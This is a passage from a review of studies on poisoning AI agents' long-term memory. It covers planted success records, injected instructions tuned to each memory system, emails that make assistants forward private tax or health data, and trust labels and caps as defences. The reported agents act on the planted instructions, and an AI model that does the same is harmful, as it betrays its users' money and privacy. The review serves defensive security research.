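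A difference between 7 and 0 out of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the warning probably changed how the model read its memory. But 20 refusals in a row are compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 16%. Han chose this pair of agent and model because earlier tests suggested that it would show the effect of labels especially clearly, so the effect might be much smaller in another pair.

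The warning applied to memory as a whole, so the test doesn't show whether a model can distinguish records marked as trusted from those marked as untrusted. Han also didn't check whether the agent still used its legitimate memories, and a model that ignored all of its memories would have refused 20 times too.

### Records of what the agent did before

Some memory systems store an outcome with each past task, such as "success" or "failed", so the agent can learn from experience. *The Envelope Layer* tests the effect of these outcomes separately, in 320 runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before the attack, Han wrote one or two records without a warning label into the agent's memory. Each described an earlier request to run the same tool. In one version the agent had refused, and in the other it had run the tool successfully. Han calls these failure and success memories, from the attacker's point of view.

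The table shows compliance rates over 20 runs for each set-up and memory condition. Han tested the two records together in both orders, so the last column has two values.

| Set-up | No memory | Refused before | Complied before | Both records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, strong label | 10% | 0% | 80% | 5%, 10% |
| Claude Code, strong label, false claim | 85% | 5% | 100% | 80%, 70% |
| OpenClaw, weak label | 55% | 20% | 95% | 80%, 90% |
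| OpenClaw, strong label | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0%, 5% |
| All four | 40% | 6% | 81% | 41%, 44% |

A single sentence about the agent's past behaviour changed the result a great deal. On Claude Code, a record of earlier compliance largely undid the effect of the strong label. When the agent also had the opposing record, the two roughly cancelled out in three of the four set-ups. Their order made no clear difference, so the model wasn't simply following the most recent one.

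Han's conclusion that memory had a larger effect than any label is true only if the two kinds of record are compared with each other, a gap of 75 points. Compared with no memory, the record of compliance raised the compliance rate by 41 points and the record of refusal lowered it by 34. The strong label changed the rate by 56 to 61 points compared with no label. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model used in the memory test, replacing the weak label with the strong one lowered compliance by 67 points. Records had larger effects in some set-ups, up to 80 points, but Han chose the set-ups partly for their very high or low starting rates, which tend to move towards the middle when a test is repeated.

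The test also doesn't isolate the effect of an outcome label, because the two records differ in what the agent did as well as in how the episode ended. A model might repeat its earlier action regardless of whether it succeeded. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing a record in which the agent ran the tool and it worked with one in which the same tool failed. Without that comparison, the result is stronger evidence that models repeat earlier actions than that they respond to the word "success".

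Han wrote the records directly into memory and didn't test whether an attacker could do so. The attack request also matched the record almost exactly, and a looser match might have a smaller effect.

### MemoryGraft: planted successes

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes how an attacker might plant false records of success in an agent's memory. The target was Data Interpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. It retrieves records of past tasks and uses them as worked examples. The attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary project notes but contains code. When the agent runs it, the code builds a memory store with 100 sensible records and 10 that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed. Tags on the poisoned records describe them as validated and safe.

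The researchers then sent the agent 12 ordinary queries. For each, the program took the three best matches by shared words and the three best by embedding, and combined the two lists. It returned 48 records in all, 23 of them (47.9%) poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. Srivastava and He explain that a record can be retrieved by matching on only one of the two measures.

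This is a retrieval effect. Srivastava and He write that the agent goes on to imitate the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often it did. Imitation is plausible, since the agents in the MINJA study copied the reasoning in poisoned examples and Han's model followed its own precedent, but this experiment did not measure it.

The experiment also doesn't show what the favourable tags contributed, because every poisoned record had them and the researchers didn't run a version without them. They describe a search index built from each record's request and response, with the tags in a separate field, so the tags may not have affected the ranking. The test is also small, and it assumes an agent that runs code it finds in documents. An attacker who can exploit that could probably do more harm than editing a memory store.

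### False memories in multiple-choice questions

*Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (Sakib and Das, 2026) lists four ways to manipulate a memory. An attacker can insert a false record, overwrite a true one, make a misleading record more salient, or make it appear to come from a trusted source. The last two are close to the labels in a memory schema, but the experiments don't test either separately from the record's content.

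In the main experiment, an agent answered questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking, first with a clean memory and then with false information in it. The answer changed in 82 of 1,064 cases, or 7.7%. GPT-5.4 mini changed at most 0.9% of its answers in any subject, while Phi3-14B, a small open model, changed between 17% and 34%. Sakib and Das count any change, even from a wrong answer to a right one. They don't report how often the models change their answers with no false memory present, so some of the changes in the smaller models may be noise.

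The results suggest that a model which already knows the answer often ignores a memory that contradicts it. This protects an agent less when it works with personal information, because the model has nothing to compare the memory with. It cannot know from its training which supplier a company uses or which payment portal it prefers.

### Telling the model not to treat memories as facts

A developer can also put a general instruction about memories in the system prompt instead of labelling individual records. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several such instructions on chat assistants. They were concerned that a model might rely too heavily on genuine memories, and didn't study attacks or agents that use tools.

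The benchmark, presented at ICML, has 500 test cases, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories that the program places in the system prompt. In 200 cases, the memories include personal details irrelevant to the question. In another 200, they contain a strong opinion that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, an engineer who considers daily meetings a waste of time asks what to include in a proposal for a team's workflow. Models tended to endorse the engineer's view instead of giving a balanced answer. The remaining 100 cases require the model to use a memory, to test whether a defence makes the assistant less useful.

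Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant details, 97.8% for opinions and 16.5% for useful memories. The first two rates are high partly because an automated search had selected cases that caused failures, and because a model failed a case if any one of three answers was bad. But the memories clearly contributed, since in a test of five models the average failure rate for opinions fell to about 30% when the assistant had no memories.

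The models failed in different ways, which matters for any warning. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for irrelevant details (4%) and opinions (59%), but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro failed in only 4% of the cases with helpful memories, but in all of the opinion cases.

*PersistBench* compares four replacement instructions on five models, with 50 cases of each kind:

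- Use memories actively to personalise every answer.
- Ignore memories unless they are strictly necessary for a correct answer.
- Apply a step-by-step test of relevance, and don't treat beliefs in memory as established facts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote this version from the benchmark's grading criteria.
- Sort memories by relevance, use the relevant ones, and never treat the user's opinions as facts. This version came from an automated search based on examples of failures.

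The instruction to ignore memories reduced their unwanted influence but also suppressed useful personalisation. The instruction to personalise every answer did the reverse. The instruction found by automated search gave the best balance, but it mainly helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick still endorsed the opinions in memory at high rates. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will obey an instruction not to treat memories as facts.

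For comparison, the researchers also used this benchmark to test filtering at retrieval. Instead of all the memories, the model received only those above a minimum similarity to the question. With the strictest threshold, 0.6, the average failure rate fell from 88% to 14% for opinions and from 50% to 0% for irrelevant details. But it rose from 20% to 97% for useful memories, because the filter removed nearly everything the model needed. Filtering worked on models that disregarded the instructions, but it made memory almost useless.

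These instructions would probably do little against some poisoned records. A rule against treating opinions as facts might stop an assistant from repeating a planted falsehood, but it wouldn't stop it from following a planted preference, such as paying Halden Supplies through a particular portal, because following relevant preferences is what the memory is for. To reject that preference, the assistant would need to know that it didn't come from the user.

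### Labels such as "importance: high" and "key fact"

None of these studies gave a reader model the same record with and without a label such as "importance: high" or "key fact", so they don't show whether such a label makes the model more likely to act on the record.

Their results can't replace that test. Han's strong label included a prohibition, whereas an importance label contains no instruction. The records of past compliance differed in content from the records of refusal. MemoryGraft's tags never varied, and *PersistBench* changed the instructions for all memories at once. A model might give extra weight to a record with a high importance score, or it might ignore the score as a detail meant for the software.

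A developer can usually hide importance scores from the reader model by leaving them out of the prompt, since only the ranking formula needs them. Key facts are harder to strip of their label. The program could drop the heading "key fact", but the model would still have to read the fact itself, with its short, confident wording.

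## Which memory designs carry injected instructions furthest?

Developers usually choose a whole memory system, with its own way of extracting, labeling, storing and retrieving information, rather than individual labels. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, tests five systems against the same attack. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Mem0 extracts facts, and Graphiti builds a knowledge graph. Letta, the successor to MemGPT, loads a small core memory in full into every session and has larger archives that the program searches. Memora stores facts with links to the sessions they came from.

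### One poisoned tool result

In each run, an agent works through a series of tasks. Each task is a separate session that starts with an empty context window, so information can carry over only through memory. After each session, the memory system processes a transcript that omits the retrieved records, so it doesn't store old memories again just because the agent read them.

The attacker adds one instruction to the end of one tool result, usually in the first session, and has no further influence. The attacker's goal depends on the domain, such as getting the agent to transfer $10 to a particular account in banking or recommend a particular hotel in travel.

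The benchmark has 155 of these task series in four domains (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack). In 93, all tasks come from one domain. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed series after about 48 sessions of harmless conversation.

*MemoryDojo* follows the instruction with these measures:

- Insertion is the share of runs in which the store contains the instruction after the poisoned session. A language model judges this and counts paraphrases and fragments as well as exact copies.
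- Retrieval is the share of later sessions in which at least one retrieved record contains the instruction.
- Persistence means that the retrieved record dates from the poisoned session. Propagation means that it is a later record, or an older one that the system has since rewritten to include the instruction.
- Run reach is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.
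- Task reach is the share of all later sessions in which it does so.

Task reach pools the sessions of all runs:

task reach = Σ_j Σ_{t > t₀} z_{j,t} / Σ_j (T_j − t₀),

where run j has T_j sessions, the attack enters in session t₀, and z is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in session t and 0 otherwise. Suppose one run has 4 later sessions and the attack works in 2 of them, while another has 16 and it works in none. Run reach is 50%, but task reach is only 10%, because the long run counts for more.

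The table shows the single-domain results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| System | Insertion | Retrieval | Acted on, given retrieval | Task reach | Run reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

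Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, and in all four the model acted on it about equally often once it was in the context. So nearly all of the difference in task reach between them came from retrieval.

A-MEM retrieves notes that can contain much of the original session, and Memora follows links from its facts back to whole sessions. Graphiti also stores whole sessions, but its search returns only short facts about relations. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word but returned facts that omitted it. Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the instruction, probably because its extraction model dropped it.

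Links can bring poisoned content into the context even when the search returns none. In one Memora run, the search returned twelve facts, none from the attacker, but the program followed a link from a harmless fact to the poisoned session and added that session to the context.

Letta's run reach is barely higher than its task reach. If all runs were equally long, the attack would have worked on 92% of later tasks in the runs it affected, compared with 46% for A-MEM. This is probably because Letta includes core memory in the context of every later session, along with any injected instruction stored there.

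### Tuning the attack to the system

A real attacker may know which memory system an agent uses, so the researchers had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the injected instruction for each system. The model received a description of how the system stores and retrieves text, and it tested versions on separate simulated tasks. When a version failed, the model was told whether the instruction was never stored, never retrieved, or ignored by the agent.

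| System | Task reach, original | Task reach, tuned | Acted on, given retrieval, tuned | Later copies, original | Later copies, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 39.7% | 62.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 32.1% | 37.7% | 52.3% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 64.1% | 22.7% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 29.3% | 21.9% | 46.1% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.4% | 18.2% | 37.3% |

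The paper reports that tuning increased task reach by about 2% to 31%, meaning percentage points, with the smallest gain for Graphiti and the largest for Letta. Tuning mostly made the model more likely to act on what it read. Retrieval rose by at most seven points for four systems and fell slightly for Graphiti. Mem0 was again the exception, because its insertion rate rose from 61% to 77%. The second model evidently produced wording that Mem0's extraction was more likely to keep.

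The last two columns show how often, among sessions that retrieved the instruction, at least one retrieved copy came from propagation. The researchers suggest that several copies can make an instruction look like established practice. That fits Han's finding that a record of earlier compliance makes a model comply again. But compliance could also produce the copies, because an agent that carries out the instruction then saves a record of doing so.

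### Other models and fuller memories

The researchers reused the tuned instructions on three more models. The table shows task reach.

| System | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 33.9% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 48.7% | 38.8% | 31.7% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 4.9% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 2.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

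Mem0 came fourth and Graphiti fifth on every model, while the order of the top three was different for each model. The comparison is slightly unfair to Luna because the second model had tuned the injected instructions against it. The researchers changed both the agent's model and the model inside each memory system, so the results don't isolate the effect of the model that reads the memories.

A model's reaction to an injected instruction in the session where it first appears predicts little about its behavior in later sessions. With Graphiti, GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the attacker in about half of the poisoned sessions but in only 0.3% of later ones.

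All of these agents started with an empty memory, which helps the attacker. The next table shows task reach on Luna in conditions less favourable to the attacker.

| System | One domain, attack at start | One domain, attack midway | Mixed domains | Mixed domains after long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 31.9% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 23.4% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
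| Mem0 | 21.0% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Much of the fall in mixed series occurs because an agent has little reason to act on an instruction about bank transfers while it compares rental cars. With Letta, the attack worked on 38% of tasks in its own domain and 6% of tasks in other domains.

Letta came first in two of the four conditions and last in another. The researchers think that existing memories affect what Letta promotes to its core memory. If core memory is empty, the attacker's instruction gets in easily and stays, but after 48 sessions of conversation it competes with much more material. Letta then retrieved the instruction in only 8% of later sessions, and the agent never acted on it.

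An attack that works on a small share of tasks can still affect many users. With Memora, the attack worked on 5.3% of tasks after a long history, but it worked at least once in 45% of runs.

### MPBench: agents that write freely

In *MemoryDojo*, every system processes every session. Many agents instead decide for themselves when to write to memory, and Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to test them. They distinguish four write channels:

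- Explicit instruction: a text tells the agent to save something, and the agent does.
- Standing policy: the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model decides what qualifies.
- Compaction: the context window fills up or the session ends, and the model condenses the session into memory.
- Experience to procedure: the agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable skill.

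Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably distinguish instructions from data or identify a statement's source. Two are in the prompts, which are vague about what to save and don't include an instruction to separate sources when summarising. The other five are in the agent's architecture. The agent stores records without checking them, all sources share one context, and an outsider can trigger compaction by sending a long text. New skills also enter memory without inspection, and an agent that keeps refining its skills may build further steps around a malicious one.

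Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on HERMES and OpenClaw, both using GPT-OSS-120B. For each agent, the first figure is the share of cases in which it stored the attacker's instruction, and the second is the share of those cases in which its later behaviour reflected the instruction.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
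| Command to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim, aimed at compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Malicious step in a new skill | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

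Multiplying the two figures gives the success rate of the whole attack, because the second counts only cases that passed the first. Averaged over the five kinds of attack that apply to both agents, that rate was about 5% on OpenClaw and 44% on HERMES.

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memory more aggressively are easier to poison. HERMES has a more permissive policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it starts compaction after only 2,200 characters. It also keeps its saved memory in the context at all times, whereas OpenClaw has to search for its records. The gap in susceptibility is large, but the test covered only these two agents and one model. The agents also differ in all of these respects at once, so the test can't show which matters most.

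OpenClaw's more cautious write policy kept out most of the false facts, while HERMES stored nearly two-thirds of them. The best of the four injected-instruction detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks containing recognisable commands, but only 43% of attacks without them, such as these false facts.

For email, Slack and web tasks, the benchmark put the hostile text directly into the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it. The text was labeled as external data, and the agent had instructions to treat such data as untrusted. The agent still stored many of the attacks, so this kind of label is not enough on its own.

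### Memory that is always in the context

An injected instruction in a searched memory store has to be retrieved before it can affect a later session, but an agent that loads all its saved memory into every session skips that step. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs more directly than MPBench does, because it tests the same email assistant with several memory stores in turn.

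The attacker sends an email containing an instruction to forward the user's message whenever the user discusses a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. After the assistant has read the email, the user holds 100 harmless sessions and then mentions something sensitive. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private information to the attacker. An automated search optimised the email separately for each subject, memory store and model, except that GPT-5 received the emails written for GPT-5-mini.

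| Memory store | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list, always in the system prompt | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0, top 10 facts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Pieces of past conversations, top 8 | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Full conversation history, as much as fits | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The always-loaded list was about as vulnerable as the searched stores on Gemini but much safer on GPT-5-mini. The assistant has to call a tool to add to the list, and its system prompt instructs it to do so when the user asks it to remember something. GPT-5-mini may have refused to save the injected instruction more often, or it may have saved it and then ignored it, and the end-to-end rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

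Small differences in this table mean little because each success rate comes from only 20 test cases, four for each of five subjects, so one case is worth five percentage points. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 harmless sessions twenty times, the standard deviation of the success rate was 43 points for the pieces of conversation and 33 for the full history. But the gap between 15% and 85% on GPT-5-mini is 14 cases out of 20, which is harder to attribute to chance.

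The effect of limiting record length also depended on the memory design. Piet and colleagues capped each record at 80 characters and optimised the email again. On Gemini, attack success fell from 80% to 20% with Mem0 and from 85% to 30% with pieces of conversation, but stayed at 85% with the explicit list. When memory is searched, the search has to return both the trigger condition and the order to send the data, and a short limit can put them in different records. The program always loads the explicit list in full, so it gets both even if they are in separate records.

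The evidence from HERMES, Letta and the explicit list suggests that deciding what to save matters more when memory is always loaded. If the system saves an injected instruction, every later session receives it. Letta's zero after a long history and GPT-5-mini's 15% show that an always-loaded store can also do well, as long as little hostile text gets into it.

### Rewriting before storage

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested how far five memory systems preserve an attack that arrives by email or calendar invitation. The systems were A-MEM, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL, which stores plans from past tasks. The agents ran on four models and had memories of a simulated five-day working week.

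The attack, called GhostWriter, uses messages that state false facts, for instance that a colleague has a new email address, or make polite requests. The attacker doesn't know how the user will phrase things later, but rewrites the message until its embedding is close to those of real emails on the same subject.

On average, the agents stored about 98% of the attacks. Only Mem0 and ExpeL stored less than 100%, which Torres and colleagues attribute to both rewriting content before saving it. Rewriting also made the records harder to retrieve. With GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agents retrieved about 94% of poisoned records, but the rates for Mem0 and ExpeL fell as low as 57% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65% with Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini and Llama turned messages into memories less accurately.

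The average activation rate across the systems was about 60%. The small store probably made the injected instruction easier to retrieve, since five days of work produce few competing records. In *MemoryDojo*, Mem0 retrieved the instruction in 38% of later sessions in mixed series and 19% after a long history.

### MemHarmBench: keeping a rule and adopting it

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent keeps an injected rule and, separately, how often it then adopts that rule. The study tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

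In one of their examples, an imported note tells the agent to name a different recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers remove the note and start a new session, where the user asks for an ordinary summary. The expense record still names the right recipient, so the correct answer is available to the agent. The benchmark has 288 cases, and in 192 of them the rule comes from external content of this kind. The table covers these 192 cases, each run three times.

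| Agent and model | Kept the rule | Adopted it, if kept | Kept and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

With both models, Claude Code stored the rule more often than OpenClaw but adopted it less often. Auditing only the stored records would have made Claude Code look less safe, although it completed fewer attacks.

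The first column is weak evidence of how often agents pick up rules from ordinary reading, because the user's first task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention. If the agent doesn't save the convention, the benchmark allows one more request.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether a user might notice the attack. In 55.7% of cases where the agent had kept the rule, averaged over the four combinations, it adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no odd behaviour such as looping. A user who only checked that the expense summary was finished would have missed the changed recipient.

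### Why the rankings disagree

Once OpenClaw had stored an instruction, it acted on it in 17% of cases on average in MPBench, but in at least 75% in *MemHarmBench*. The studies used different models, and the later tasks in *MemHarmBench* directly require the value that the stored instruction changes. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang and colleagues also switched off OpenClaw's memory search when they restored its memory files, so the agent presumably received the instruction by another route. OpenClaw's reliance on search may have protected it in MPBench.

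Mem0 ranked fourth of five on every model in *MemoryDojo*. In *Trojan Hippo*, it had the highest attack success rate of the four stores on GPT-5-mini and the lowest on the other two models. The studies tested different versions of Mem0. The version Piet and colleagues describe reconciles new facts with old ones, while the version in *MemoryDojo* only adds facts. The attacks also differed, and requesting a $10 transfer takes less text than giving an instruction with a condition attached.

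Results also differ on how long an attack lasts. In *MemHarmBench*, four unrelated sessions reduced adoption on Claude Code from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini. Piet and colleagues found no steady decline over 100 sessions. In *MemoryDojo*'s mixed series, the effect weakened over time in four systems and held steady in Letta.

None of these comparisons can show the effect of a single label. A-MEM and Graphiti differ in what they extract, how they store and rank it, how they present it to the model, and how much text they return. In *MemoryDojo*, A-MEM returned five notes including linked ones, Graphiti returned ten short facts, and Mem0 returned twenty. A-MEM's high task reach is therefore not evidence against tags or links, and Graphiti's low task reach doesn't show that a graph is safer. Returning whole notes instead of short facts might explain the difference,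 but testing that would require one system that can do both.

One smaller experiment in *MemHarmBench* changed only the field stating what the rule applied to, leaving the attacker's text the same. The field either matched the record in the later task or conflicted with it. In 120 pairs of runs for each model on Claude Code, the share of agents that kept the rule was 20 percentage points lower when the field conflicted. Later adoption of the rule fell by 20 points with GPT-5 and 15 with Gemini.

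Agents that kept the rule despite the conflict still adopted it in 62.5% and 66.7% of cases, respectively. At those rates, storing the rule less often would account for about 13 points of the drop in adoption, so the field probably had most of its effect when the agent decided what to save. In some runs, GPT-5 reconciled the mismatch and kept the rule. The field was in the attacker's document, not the memory schema, but researchers could use the same paired design to test the effect of changing one label on a stored record.

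## Can source and trust labels keep injected memories from being used?

The source field in the office assistant's records affects neither the ranking nor the reader model's input. A developer could turn it into a trust label and add that label to the ranking formula, so that a record from the user ranks above an equally relevant one from a stranger's email. The program can set the label from the channel each record came through, without judging the content, so an attacker can't get an email labeled as user input by changing what it says.

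Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this idea on Aegis, an open-source memory system that assigns each record a trust value from 0 to 1 when storing it. Tool results, web pages and messages from other agents are untrusted and get 0. The genuine conversations in the tests were classed as internal and got 0.7. The highest level, system, gets 1. A program that writes to memory can claim a lower trust level than its own but not a higher one. The value depends only on the channel a record came through, so it doesn't show whether the record is accurate.

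### False statements without instructions

Karunanidhi poisoned LongMemEval, the set of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model was given the question and its true answer, and wrote three short exchanges that state a false answer. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists and the false exchanges give the number as 15. The false exchanges contain no commands or trigger phrases. Each question had its own memory of roughly 250 records, from which the program returned 15 records. The 360 false records made up 1.2% of all records.

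Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A false record ranked first for every question. False records made up 20% of the retrieved context, or three of 15 records, so the program must have returned all three false ones nearly every time.

Karunanidhi calls this the weakest attack of its kind and treats the damage as a lower bound, because nobody optimised the text against the retriever. But the attacker did have one advantage, since the model that wrote the false exchanges knew the exact question and reused its key words. An attacker who has to guess how a user will phrase a question, like the one in Tian and colleagues' study, would probably do less damage than these figures suggest.

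Aegis also screens every record before storing it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other sensitive data, applies fixed rules to detect injected instructions, and can ask a language model to classify the text. The screening refused none of the 360 false records. On a separate set of 250 injected instructions of the kind found in tool results, the full pipeline caught 83.2%, and it raised false alarms on 3.5% of harmless sentences that contain suspicious words. Without the language model, those rates were 62.0% and 1.5%. The abstract pairs the full pipeline's 83.2% with the 1.5% false alarm rate from the version without the language model.

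The screening is therefore a fairly good detector of commands, and these records contained none. A filter would need the correct number, 20, to detect that 15 playlists is wrong. Karunanidhi concludes that no filter that looks only at the new text can reliably catch such an attack, and this seems right. A filter that also searched the existing memory, which already held the correct number, would find two conflicting records, and their trust labels could help it choose between them. Karunanidhi didn't test such a filter.

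### The lead a false record needs

If Aegis can't keep false records out, its ranking has to keep them away from the reader model. The score of a record is

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust + other terms,

where the other terms cover matters such as the record's age and its past usefulness. Suppose an untrusted record u and an internal record i are equal in those terms. Then u ranks higher when

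w_s · s_u > w_s · s_i + 0.7 · w_t,

where s_u and s_i are the two similarities and 0.7 is the gap between the trust values. Dividing by w_s gives

s_u − s_i > 0.7 · w_t / w_s.

The right-hand side is the margin, the lead in similarity that the untrusted record needs. (The sentence that introduces this inequality in the paper reverses its direction, but the figure caption and the results agree with the version here.)

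Aegis's default weights, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, let trust offset a similarity lead of up to 0.175. The false records were worded like the questions and led the true evidence by 0.32, so the default weights couldn't stop them. Karunanidhi then tried weights of 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, which raise the limit to 0.544.

| Store and trust weight | Accuracy | False records in context | False record ranked first |
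|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, trust ignored | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, 0.15 | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, 0.35 | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

The agent answered two more questions correctly with the default weights than with no trust term, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). The higher weight clearly helped, but accuracy reached only 56% of its original level.

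Karunanidhi's company develops Aegis, but favouritism is less of a concern than usual because Karunanidhi reports that a defence switched on by default did nothing. The larger concern is that all the figures come from one memory system, one encoder and one reader model.

### When true evidence comes from an untrusted channel

In the tests so far, every untrusted record was false and every internal record was genuine, so the trust label alone was enough to tell them apart. Karunanidhi built two more memory stores to separate a record's source from whether it was true.

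In the first, 18.7% of the records were harmless but untrusted, and the same false records were added. About 94% of the untrusted records were now harmless, and none of them contained evidence for an answer. Raising the trust weight to 0.35 increased accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%. Karunanidhi warns that this is the best case, because the label also removed many harmless distractions. But that can hardly explain the whole improvement over the 47.5% in the earlier test, since the clean store contained all the same distractions and accuracy with it was still 85.0%.

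The second store had no false records, but the records with the true answers were untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% when the program ignored trust to 4.2% when it gave trust a weight of 0.35. At that weight, the program retrieved no records with true answers for any of the 120 questions.

The following example, with invented similarities, shows how this happens. Someone asks the office assistant when Halden Supplies invoices fall due.

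| Record | Channel | Similarity | Score, trust weight 0.15 | Score, trust weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent email, worded like the question | Untrusted | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.405 |
| User's note with the true terms | Internal | 0.58 | 0.453 | 0.506 |
| User's note about another supplier | Internal | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.425 |
| Halden's own email with the true terms | Untrusted | 0.58 | 0.348 | 0.261 |

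The higher weight moves the fraudulent email from first place to third. But it also puts Halden's own email last, behind a note about a different company. At this weight, any internal record with a similarity above 0.036 outranks the genuine email, and a store of 250 records will almost always contain 15 such records. Without the user's note of the true terms, the assistant would not retrieve the right answer, even though it was in memory.

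In the example, the fraudulent email also always ranks above the genuine one. Both have a trust value of 0, so only similarity separates them, and the fraudster has copied the wording of the question. Karunanidhi writes that the higher weight prevents untrusted records from ranking once a moderately similar internal record exists. That is true of first place, but any record in the top fifteen enters the context. At this weight, false records still filled 8.8% of the context in the original poisoned store. Genuine records filled none of it in the store with untrusted evidence, so the label excluded honest outside information more thoroughly than it excluded the attack.

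Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this formula would be satisfactory, although the tests cover only two. Weights of 0.25 and 0.50, for example, would give a margin of 0.35, just enough to rank the true evidence above these false records. But genuine evidence from outside would still rank below every internal record less than 0.35 behind it, and an attacker who optimised the text might exceed the margin anyway. The conclusion is therefore plausible for this encoder, but with an encoder that spreads similarities more widely, genuine outside evidence could more easily outrank internal records.

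Few real systems would receive all their evidence through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional to the untrusted share, so an agent that gets 10% of its evidence this way would lose about 10% of its answers. An assistant that reads a company's mail could lose far more. The failure is easy to notice, though, because 96.2% of the model's answers were "I don't know" responses.

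### A cap on untrusted records

Instead of a penalty, Karunanidhi proposes a limit on how much of the retrieved context untrusted records may fill, but hasn't built or tested it. For example, the program could reserve three of the 15 places for untrusted records and the other 12 for trusted ones. An attacker could then fill at most three places, however well the text matched the query, and genuine outside evidence could still be retrieved.

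Based on the paper's figures, the size of the cap would probably matter a great deal. Without any defence, the false records filled three of the 15 places, and accuracy fell to 30.0%. A cap of three would have let all of them in, while a cap of one would admit one false record alongside 14 trusted ones. The reader model might well ignore that record if the trusted ones included the true answer.

But if the true answer is also in an untrusted record, it competes with the false records for the reserved places. The false records were ahead by 0.32 in similarity, so they would usually take those places. A cap would fix the problem in the last store, which had no attacker, but it would help much less when an agent learns something from outside while an attacker is planting false records about the same subject.

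### Trust scores from a language model

A program that labels records by channel gives honest and dishonest emails the same label. Sunil and colleagues, who repeated MINJA on a medical agent, tried scoring each record's trustworthiness individually. A guard model assesses whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct. Further checks lower the score if the text resembles a known attack, such as an instruction to use one patient's file in place of another's. Their program stores only records that score high enough. Scores then decline with age, and the program ignores any record whose score falls below a threshold.

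Sunil and colleagues ran 101 attack queries against this defence with each of two models, which served as both agent and guard.

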